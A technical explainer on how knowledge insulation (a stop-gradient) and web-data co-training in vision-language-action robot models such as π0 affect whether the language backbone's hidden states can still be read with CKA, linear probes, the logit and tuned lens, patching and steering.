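# Gradient insulation and web-data co-training in vision-language-action models: what they do to the readability of the language backbone

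## What is a vision-language-action model, and which losses train it?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon in the bin", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has already learned from images and text on the web and answers in words, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The part of the VLA that comes from the VLM is called the backbone. Many recent designs add a second, smaller network, the action expert, which starts from random weights and turns the backbone's features into motor commands.

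The further training changes the backbone, and two practices aim to limit the damage. Gradient insulation blocks the action expert's training signal before it reaches the backbone. Web co-training mixes ordinary image-and-text tasks into the robot data. Engineers adopted both to get robots that learn faster and follow instructions better, but the practices also bear on whether researchers can still interpret the backbone. The tools that translate a language model's internal states into words may not work once the network has learned to move a robot arm.

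### From pixels and words to an answer

PaliGemma, the VLM inside the π0 family of robot models, joins an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to Gemma, a language model of two billion (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *PaliGemma*). The encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 vectors, called image tokens, one for each small patch. Text is also split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own vector. A single linear layer brings the image tokens to the same size as the word vectors, and the language model then processes both as one sequence.

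That language model is a transformer, a stack of 18 identical layers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of such networks, describes the stack in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each position in the sequence. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its results back in two steps. In the attention step, each position computes a query, compares it with the keys of other positions, and adds a weighted mix of their values, so information moves between positions. The feed-forward step then works on each position alone. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the next piece of the answer. Because layers only add to the vector, it has the same dimensions in the middle of the stack as at the end. Researchers can therefore apply the unembedding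 matrix early and look at the resulting words, a technique called the logit lens.

A network is trained to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. For text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token. For each weight in the network, the gradient measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss along the connections that the forward computation used. A weight with no such path to the loss gets no update from it, and gradient insulation relies on this.

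PaliGemma's main training stage ran through a billion examples of captioning, transcribing text in pictures, answering questions and locating objects. Fine-tuning means carrying on from the resulting weights with new data. For a robot the new data are demonstrations: a person steers the machine by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the commands. Behaviour cloning trains the network to reproduce the person's commands from the same images and instruction. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective as

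$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ for the images and joint positions at time $t$, and $\ell$ for the instruction. The actions $a_{t:t+H}$ form a chunk, a short run of future commands that the model predicts together. The formula rewards correct movement, regardless of whether the network can still describe the scene.

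### Three ways to get an action out

The oldest method treats movement as text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) coined the term "vision-language-action model" for it in *RT-2*. They divided each continuous dimension of movement into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, so that one command became eight integers: six for the shift and rotation of the robot's hand, one for the gripper and one to end the episode. The backbone predicts these action tokens as it predicts words, with the same unembedding matrix and the same loss. In one version of RT-2 the integers already had their own tokens, while in the other the team overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. Later tokenizers such as FAST compress a whole chunk of actions into fewer tokens.

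A regression head predicts continuous actions instead of tokens from a vocabulary. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) replaced the output layer of OpenVLA, an open model that predicted action tokens, with a small network that maps the final hidden states to continuous commands. The loss is the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions. Their recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, produces a whole chunk of actions in one pass. It predicts only one chunk per situation, which is awkward when half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right.

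Flow matching handles that case, and it is how most action experts learn. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, pick a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blend them:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. As $\tau$ rises, the blend moves along a straight line with constant velocity $A - \epsilon$. The expert sees only the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$ (images, instruction, joint positions), and has to predict that velocity:

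$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{A,\,o,\,\epsilon,\,\tau} \left\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over demonstrations, noise samples and values of $\tau$, and $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To act, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and repeatedly adds the predicted velocity times a small step $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten steps turn noise into a usable chunk, and different starting noise can produce a different, equally valid movement. The signs here follow *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) prints the target as $\epsilon - A$, which would make its own update rule move away from the demonstration. This looks like a notation error, and it doesn't affect which weights the loss can update.

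### How the expert attaches to the backbone

In π0, the backbone and the expert are one transformer with two sets of weights. The backbone's weights, about three billion parameters, process image and instruction tokens, while the expert's 300 million process joint positions and noisy actions. The two sets interact only in the attention step of each layer, where queries from the action positions attend to keys and values from the backbone.

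A mask stops the image and instruction positions from attending to the robot's state or actions. Black and colleagues added it to keep the backbone operating under conditions close to those of its original training. In the forward pass, information therefore flows only from the backbone to the expert. During training, gradients from the expert's errors flow back through the backbone's keys and values and adjust its weights at every depth. Because π0 uses only the outputs at the action positions, its robot training has no loss term that pushes hidden states to resemble words.

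NVIDIA's humanoid model, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), uses cross-attention instead. A complete VLM processes the images and the instruction, and a separate network produces the actions. That network alternates between layers where the action positions attend to each other and layers where they attend to the VLM's features. These features all come from the VLM's twelfth layer, because the team found that a middle layer gave faster inference and higher success rates than the last one. NVIDIA also froze the language part of the VLM and trained the rest, so the expert's loss can change the image encoder but not the language model.

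In both designs, the expert gets all its information about the scene and the instruction from the backbone. If the pretrained features lack something useful for control, such as the exact distance from gripper to handle, the flow-matching loss falls when the backbone starts to supply it, but the backbone may not supply it in a form that resembles language.

### Why engineers moved to continuous experts

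The main reason was speed. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, compared two versions of π0 on the same graphics card. The version with an expert produced one second of movement within about 100 milliseconds, while the version that decoded action tokens one after another needed about 750. Token decoding took 30 to 60 passes through the two-billion-parameter language model, against ten passes through the small expert. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, put the same gap as control rates: 10 Hz for π0 and 1.3 Hz for the autoregressive alternative. (The rate counts chunks. A chunk holds up to 50 commands, so the arm itself can receive them at 50 Hz.)

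The gap in these 2025 figures has since narrowed. *FASTer*, published in December 2025, presents a model that emits several action tokens per pass. On newer hardware and a simulated single-arm benchmark, it took 112 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 176 for π0 and 197 to 556 for π0 with FAST tokens. On a robot with 21 degrees of freedom, it was only about as fast as π0, at around 230 milliseconds. Speed alone no longer rules out action tokens, but Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, still list the flow-matching expert as the default in frontier systems.

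Those timings use the benchmark *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Its suites vary spatial layout, objects, goals or a mixture of these. Leading models now succeed on 97 or 98 percent of trials, but Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two models that had scored above 90 percent fell to zero when the objects were moved slightly, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understood the instruction.

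### The losses that can reach the backbone

Three training signals compete for the backbone's weights: the loss on text, the loss on action tokens, and the loss from the expert or regression head on continuous actions. Driess and colleagues combine all three in one sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action tokens}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the flow-matching term and each example contributes only the terms for which it has labels. A captioned web photo has no robot actions, so it trains the text term alone. Published models differ in which of these signals they let through during robot training.

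| Model | Text loss on web data | Action-token loss | Continuous-action loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | reaches the backbone | reaches the backbone | absent |
| π0 | absent | absent | reaches the backbone |
| π0 with FAST tokens | absent | reaches the backbone | absent |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuning stage | absent | absent | reaches the backbone |
| GR00T N1 | absent | absent | reaches the image encoder only |
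| Knowledge insulation, full recipe | reaches the backbone | reaches the backbone | blocked |

The last row is the recipe that Driess and colleagues proposed. It depends on a stop-gradient, which passes numbers forward unchanged and lets no gradient back. *FineART* (2026), which applies the recipe to a two-armed robot, notes that the backbone still receives the full gradient from the text and action-token losses, though the word "insulation" can suggest otherwise. The backbone therefore still learns about movement through those losses.

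Researchers disagree about how much the route matters for performance. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026), a study of driving models, found that blocking the expert's gradient had little effect on open-loop driving error (the gap between predicted and recorded driving) as long as the backbone also learned from action tokens. The two signals seem to be partial substitutes. But two backbones can drive equally well with very different hidden states, and the study leaves the effect on the VLM's representations to future work.

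There is some reason to expect the three losses to affect the backbone's hidden states differently. The text loss acts through the unembedding matrix and pushes hidden states towards ordinary words. The action-token loss acts through the same matrix but pushes them towards symbols that stand for movements. The flow-matching loss bypasses the matrix, so it does not directly push hidden states towards anything in the vocabulary. However, this argument rests only on how the losses connect to the network, and a network with billions of weights may have room to learn motor control without changing how it represents words. Experiments on the hidden states are needed to show which losses change those representations, and how.

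## What would it mean for a policy's internals to stay readable in language?

Hidden states, the vectors that the backbone computes at each position after each layer, can be "readable" in four senses. They may keep the same arrangement relative to one another as in the original VLM. A separately trained classifier may recover a fact from them, such as which object the instruction names. The unembedding matrix may map them to sensible words. And the concept behind those words may influence what the robot does. A network can lose some of these properties and keep the rest, but studies of robot policies often measure one and discuss another.

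### A rotated state

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words, "left" with unembedding row (1, 0) and "up" with unembedding row (0, 1). A word's score is the dot product of its row with the state, so the state (3, 1) scores 3 for "left" and 1 for "up", and reads as "left". Now suppose robot training rotates every state by 90 degrees, sending (x, y) to (−y, x), but leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged.

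| Original state | Scores (left, up) | Word | Rotated state | Scores (left, up) | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1 | left | (−1, 3) | −1, 3 | up |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3 | up | (−3, 1) | −3, 1 | up |

The rotation removes no information, but both rotated states read as "up", so anyone relying on the words would wrongly conclude that the network had stopped distinguishing the two directions. The dot product of the two states is 6 before and after the rotation. A classifier that computes x − y, with positive values meaning "left", gives 2 and −2 on the original states but −4 on both rotated ones. If retrained, it can learn x + y instead, which gives 2 and −2 on the rotated states.

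The robot's behavior depends on the layers that come next. If they adapted to the rotation during the same training, the arm still goes left. If the unembedding matrix comes next, the model's own answer changes to "up". Real training won't produce such a simple rotation, but it can change the directions that represent a concept.

### Geometry: centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of states in two networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks, stack the states into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version is

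$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the overlap between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, the two tables of dot products between every pair of inputs. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to a scale factor. Rotations cannot lower it, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) shows in one line: for any rotation $R$, $(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. The states in the example therefore have a CKA of exactly 1 with their originals.

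Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotations because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features along different axes. But a VLA starts with the same axes and unembedding matrix as the VLM it came from, so anyone reading its activations through the vocabulary needs to know if they have rotated. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) similarly objects that shuffling the order of an image's pixels leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial structure.

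A high CKA score can also hide changes in important directions that have little variance, because the directions with the most variance dominate the formula. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA responds weakly to the removal of low-variance components, even ones that a classifier needs. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directional words such as "left" in instructions to GR00T N1.7, a robot policy, the predicted action changed by some of the largest amounts they measured, while CKA in the action module barely changed. The ordinary estimate of CKA also approaches 1 when there are far more dimensions than examples, because unrelated vectors are then nearly perpendicular and both tables of dot products approach the same pattern. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends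 a debiased version for this reason.

Low CKA scores are also hard to interpret. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the states, or even just one, far along one direction can sharply reduce CKA, even if the next layer ignores that direction. They also trained networks to have a high or low CKA score with little change in behaviour. A drop in CKA after robot training therefore shows that the states changed, but not whether they can still be read as words.

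### Recoverable information: linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on hidden states while the network itself stays fixed. For a property with several possible labels, it computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the state and only $W$ and $b$ learn. For a continuous quantity such as the gripper's height, the output is simply $Wh+b$. Good accuracy on states that the probe did not train on means that the information is there in linear form. Since $W$ adapts to the states, a probe retrained after the rotation loses nothing.

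That flexibility is also the method's main weakness, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews at length. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore adds a control task whose labels are random, so that only memorisation by the probe can produce a good score. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

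$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Even a selective probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe recovers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on synthetic tasks and found that probes could recover properties well above chance even when they were random noise with no bearing on the task.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, demonstrated the gap in robot policies. They kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13 percent. Yet linear probes on the instruction tokens of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two of the four, recovered the requested object almost perfectly. The probe result is modest, because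 the prompt contains the object's name and a probe can succeed if some trace of that word survives. But it rules out the explanation that the policies had lost the name of the target.

### Decoding into the vocabulary: the logit lens and value vectors

The logit lens trains nothing. With the unembedding matrix written as $W_U$, and the network's final normalization applied first, the reading at layer $\ell$ is

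$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The true output is $\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k)\,W_U$, where $F_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds. The lens sets all the remaining updates to zero, which is harmless near the end of the network but a large assumption near the beginning.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the resulting bias. They averaged the lens's word probabilities over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the averaged final output. The two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. These are all ordinary language models, so a middle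 layer that decodes to nonsense in a VLA may have done so before robot training.

Their correction, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the average update that the logit lens leaves out, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts from the axes of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer. In the two-dimensional example, an $A$ that rotates by 90 degrees in the opposite direction turns (−1, 3) back into (3, 1), and the reading returns to "left". Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the difference between the lens's output distribution and the network's final one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This target keeps the lens from learning facts that the network doesn't express. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026)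 points out that training on the correct answers instead may bring out structure that the network never uses.

If a robot policy was trained without a text loss, its final layer may no longer produce sensible words, and a lens trained perfectly to match that layer would reproduce the nonsense. A researcher could train the lens to match the original VLM's answers instead, but the lens would then be a probe with outside labels and would need a control task.

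Weights can be decoded in a similar way. A feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad r_i = E\,v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a fixed output direction $v_i$, called its value vector, and a coefficient $m_i$ that depends on the input. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix $E$ gives each token a score, and these scores rank the vocabulary. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, 37 percent of the top tokens belonged to such a pattern, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. In a second model, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 percent.

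The random baseline is needed because people find themes in word lists that have none. The ranking is also static, so it shows only which words a neuron would promote if it fired. After robot training, a neuron may keep its list of kitchen words but never fire again, or fire for a different reason. Checking this requires measuring the coefficients $m_i$ on real inputs.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found that the values in GPT-2's attention layers match the model's words only after multiplication by the layer's output matrix. These values, which attention passes between positions, are separate from the value vectors of feed-forward neurons. The action expert in π0 reads the backbone's keys and values directly and applies its own output matrix. So the vectors that pass from the backbone to the expert would not decode to words as they stand, even if the backbone were identical to the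 original VLM.

### Why a lens can fail after fine-tuning

When a lens that worked on the VLM fails on the VLA, the concept may have disappeared, or it may have moved to a direction that the old lens doesn't fit. Fine-tuning can cause such a move by changing a middle layer and the layers after it together. The robot then still uses "left" correctly, but the unembedding matrix returns the wrong word when applied to the middle layer. A probe trained on the VLM fails for the same reason, and retraining it on the VLA's activations shows whether the concept is still there.

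Small changes in activations can disrupt a network. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied an image network that learned new classes in stages. Activations in the later part of the network changed only slightly, as measured by CKA, but this severely damaged how the network functioned because layers depended on the activations' exact position.

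Belrose and colleagues, however, found that a lens can still work after fine-tuning. They trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied its translations to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of conversations they found no significant difference. But Vicuna was fine-tuned on text, which kept training its hidden states to predict words. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to robot training recipes that keep a text loss, but a poor guide to π0, which had none.

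*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys some newer methods, including Patchscopes and LatentQA, that use a language model to explain a hidden state in sentences. These methods could run into the same difficulty, and a VLA whose text ability has decayed would be bad at interpreting its own states.

### Causes: patching and steering

None of the methods so far shows that a decoded concept affects movement. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, makes this point about the logit lens and pairs each reading with an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, such as an instruction with "left" changed to "right". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with the activation at one layer $\ell$ replaced by its clean counterpart, and measures the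 difference:

$$\text{effect}_\ell = m_{\text{patched at } \ell} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $m$ can be any number computed from a run's output. Wulff and Cangelosi used the flow-matching loss against the original demonstration. This measure can show that wording influences the action, but not that the robot understood it. A patch also carries over everything in the activation. If the predicted action changes, that layer matters, but the word decoded there with a lens may not be the reason.

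Patching needs a separate run for every location, so many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the results from gradients with less compute. Wulff and Cangelosi found that its reliability varies between models, with a correlation with true patching of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and only 0.09 in π0.5.

Steering tests a chosen direction more directly. It adds a vector $v$ to the state, with a strength $\alpha$:

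$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

If $v$ came from the word "left" and the arm then moves left, the decoded concept has, or at least can have, a causal role. However, a strong push may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and so trigger behaviour through a route that is normally inactive. In a version of this test, Geva and colleagues cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost half by raising the coefficients of ten value vectors.

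However, a model's internal states can influence its output without being readable as words. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built steering vectors for 12 simple language tasks, such as naming antonyms, in six models. Each vector was the average difference between states with and without worked examples in the prompt. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer. The reverse happened in three. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of the 14 gaps that Nadaf tested, but it could only shift and rescale each dimension separately, so it could not have undone a rotation. A small nonlinear probe, which is a stricter check, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, while every decoder failed in the other five.

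Language-only models already contain directions that influence their output but don't translate into words. Finding one in a VLA is evidence that robot training put it there only if the same test doesn't find it in the original VLM.

### Words, action tokens or neither

After robot training, a hidden state may still decode to ordinary words that fit the scene, such as "spoon" or "left". It may instead decode to action tokens, which the tokenizer can convert back into motion, or to neither. A state that decodes to neither but still determines movement is a motor code in the strong sense.

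Action tokens are easy to mistake for noise. In the RT-2 version that overwrites existing tokens, software using the original word list would print obscure fragments where the network had encoded, say, a small shift of the hand. In the version that uses ordinary integers, "127" might be a number or a position. With FAST, each token covers only part of a compressed chunk, so reconstructing the motion takes the whole sequence. Once decoded, the tokens show where the arm is heading but not why, so a monitor that searches them for the concept "knife" would find nothing.

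A failed logit lens isn't enough evidence to call a state a motor code. The corresponding state in the original VLM should decode properly on the same input, and the policy's state should remain unreadable after a change of axes fitted with proper controls. Otherwise it could be a word whose representation has been rotated, like "left" in the earlier example. Patching or steering the state should also change the robot's movement, since a state with no effect on movement isn't being used to control it.

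A motor code may still be readable to some tools, such as a probe that recovers joint angles from it. Jiang and colleagues built an "action lens", which applies the policy's action readout to intermediate states while the policy generates a movement. The result is a provisional action rather than a word. These tools help an engineer who wants to predict the motion, but not a monitor that works in language. A single state can also combine several directions, so one position in the backbone can contain both a direction that reads as "spoon" and another that encodes a grip force no word describes.

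## How does knowledge insulation work, and what did its first tests show?

π0 had trouble following instructions. Told to put a spoon in the bin, the robot picked up a piece of trash instead. Driess and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, suspected the action expert, because it starts from random weights and its errors train the backbone from the first step. In May 2025 they published a recipe called knowledge insulation, which changes π0's training in three ways. The backbone learns to predict actions as tokens, it keeps training on web images and text, and a stop-gradient keeps the expert's errors out of it.

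### The loss and the attention mask

The company's previous model, π0.5, had reached a similar mixture in two stages. Black and colleagues trained its backbone on text and action tokens for 280,000 steps, then attached a new expert and trained on tokens and continuous actions together for another 80,000. Driess and colleagues do everything in one stage. Written out with its masks, their three-part loss is

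$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j M^{\text{tok}}_j \log p_\theta(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j}) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\text{act}}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o) - (A-\epsilon)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term covers every token the backbone should predict, both words and FAST tokens. $M^{\text{tok}}_j$ is 1 at positions whose next token counts towards the loss and 0 elsewhere. $M^{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the example contains robot actions. A recording of someone clearing a table trains both terms, with the same movement serving as a target for the backbone as FAST tokens and for the expert as continuous numbers. Some recordings also include a written label for the next step, which the backbone learns to predict.

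The training sequence contains each action twice, as FAST tokens and in continuous form. If the expert could attend to the FAST tokens during training, it could learn to translate them into continuous actions, and would then fail on a real robot, where those tokens are absent. The attention mask prevents this. Images, instruction and joint positions form a prefix whose tokens all attend to each other and to nothing else. FAST tokens attend only to the prefix and to earlier FAST tokens. The expert's positions attend only to the prefix and to each other.

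In π0, the image and instruction tokens couldn't attend to the robot's joint positions either. In the new recipe's standard form, software rounds the joint positions to whole numbers and writes them into the prompt as text, so the backbone's states at every prefix position can depend on them. A researcher who finds posture information in an insulated backbone therefore can't assume that training put it there for the expert to use, because the prompt already contains it.

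The closest earlier design was HybridVLA, which also trains on tokens and continuous actions at once. Its attention mask lets the action tokens attend to the continuous inputs, which are noisy copies of the correct actions. When Driess and colleagues retrained HybridVLA with an action expert on their own data, it did much worse on one of their tasks, and they attribute this to the mask. But HybridVLA also uses simple binned tokens instead of FAST, so the mask may not explain the whole gap.

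### Where the stop-gradient goes

The expert reads the backbone only through attention, and this interface is fairly narrow. At each of the 18 layers, the expert has access to one key and one value per backbone position, each a vector of 256 numbers, while the backbone's hidden state at that position has 2,048.

Write $b$ for positions that the backbone's weights process and $a$ for the expert's. Leaving out the usual scaling factor, the backbone's attention is ordinary self-attention:

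$$E_b = P_{bb}V_b, \qquad P_{bb} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_b K_b^\top + C_b\big)$$

The expert's positions attend to the backbone and to themselves:

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a, \qquad (P_{ab},\,P_{aa}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_a\,[\mathrm{sg}(K_b);\,K_a]^\top + C_a\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are queries, keys and values, and $C$ is the mask, with 0 where attention is allowed and $-\infty$ where it isn't. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. It has two properties:

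$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

The first property leaves the forward pass unchanged. For given weights, $E_a$ comes out the same number for number with or without the operator, and so does the robot's action. The second property removes the gradient. The flow-matching loss depends on the backbone's weights $\theta_b$ only through the keys and values that the expert reads, so the chain rule gives, as *FineART* works out for its own version of the recipe,

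$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}}{\partial \theta_b} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{18}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}}{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^\ell)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^\ell)}{\partial \theta_b} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}}{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b^\ell)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b^\ell)}{\partial \theta_b}\right) = 0$$

The second factor in every product is zero, so no gradient passes through the operator to any weight that helped produce a key or value, including those in the image encoder and every earlier layer. The text and action-token losses are computed from $E_b$, so their gradients bypass the operator.

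Insulation leaves the computation unchanged only within a single forward pass. After one update, the insulated backbone has different weights from a coupled one, which receives the expert's gradient. By the end of training, the two may compute quite different things from the same image.

The split also removes the need to tune $\alpha$. In a coupled model, $\alpha$ controls how much of the backbone's update comes from the expert, and Black and colleagues set it to 10. With the stop-gradient, the flow-matching term trains a separate set of weights, so Driess and colleagues could set $\alpha$ to 1.

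### A network with two weights

The argument about random experts is easier to see with single numbers. Let the backbone compute $h = wx$ and the expert compute $uh$. The input $x$ is 1, the pretrained weight $w$ is 2, and the correct action is 3. With squared error, the loss and its gradients are

$$\mathcal{L} = (uwx - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = 2(uwx-3)\,ux, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} = 2(uh-3)\,h$$

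The expert's starting weight $u$ is random. Suppose it is either 0.5 or −0.5.

| Starting $u$ | Output | Gradient on $w$, coupled | Gradient on $w$, insulated | Gradient on $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| −0.5 | −1 | +4 | 0 | −16 |

Training moves a weight against its gradient, so the first expert raises $w$ and the second lowers it, even though the input, target and pretrained backbone are the same. The direction depends on the random sign of $u$, not on any error in the backbone. The update to $u$, by contrast, is in the right direction in both rows.

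In the toy network, this phase lasts only one step. With a step size of 0.1, the second expert's weight jumps from −0.5 to 1.1, and its gradient makes sense from then on. But the loss has no term that returns $w$ to its original value. The coupled runs settle at about $w = 2.23$ and $w = 1.92$, while the insulated run keeps $w = 2$ and learns $u = 1.5$. All three produce the correct action. If another part of the network had learned to turn $h$ into words when $w$ was 2, only the insulated run would leave that part's input unchanged. Experiments would have to show how far this carries over to a backbone with billions of weights. The toy also leaves out the action-token loss, which changes the backbone even in an insulated model.

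In the same toy example, insulation fails when the backbone doesn't supply what the expert needs. If the pretrained weight is 0, then $h$ is 0, the gradient on $u$ is also 0, and an insulated expert never learns anything. A coupled expert would still learn, because with $u = 0.5$ the gradient on $w$ is −3, which moves $w$ away from 0.

### Tests on robots

Driess and colleagues ran each policy for ten episodes per task on real robots and gave points for partial progress. In the items-in-drawer task, a single arm in a kitchen absent from the training data opens a drawer, puts three objects in it and closes it, for up to five points. In shirt folding, two arms fold a T-shirt and get up to five points for how square and smooth it looks. In table bussing, an arm sorts twelve objects into separate bins for dishes and trash, following spoken-style commands about what to pick up. The team also tested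 a wheeled two-armed robot on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, including making a bed and putting dishes in a sink.

The full recipe scored highest in the real-world tests. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) reports p-values for two of the tasks, which show which gaps are hard to explain by chance. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the two policies were equally good.

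| Full recipe compared with | Items in drawer | Shirt folding |
|---|---|---|
| Same training without the stop-gradient | 0.049 | 0.083 |
| π0 with FAST tokens | 0.030 | 0.782 |
| π0 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Frozen backbone | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

The recipe clearly beats π0, but the evidence that the stop-gradient itself helps is much weaker. The gap on shirt folding could be chance. On the drawer task, the p-value is just under 0.05, before any correction for the four comparisons made on that task. The drawer comparison also may not isolate the stop-gradient. The paper defines the coupled model as the full recipe without the stop-gradient, but its discussion of instruction following on that task seems to describe the model as having no web data either.

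The coupled model also did well on table bussing, at least when the team trained on data from one type of robot. π0 with FAST tokens followed commands well too, but it took twice as long to clear the table because its decoding is slow.

On DROID, a benchmark of tabletop tasks with a real arm, the full recipe scored 0.55 ± 0.09, π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09 and π0 with FAST tokens 0.45 ± 0.09. These ranges overlap. (The main text calls the DROID model a generalist trained on many robots, while the appendix lists it as a specialist trained on DROID alone.) In the LIBERO simulator, the recipe set a record on two suites, but the comparison with π0 is close to a draw:

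| Success rate, percent | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated, fine-tuned from the generalist | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |

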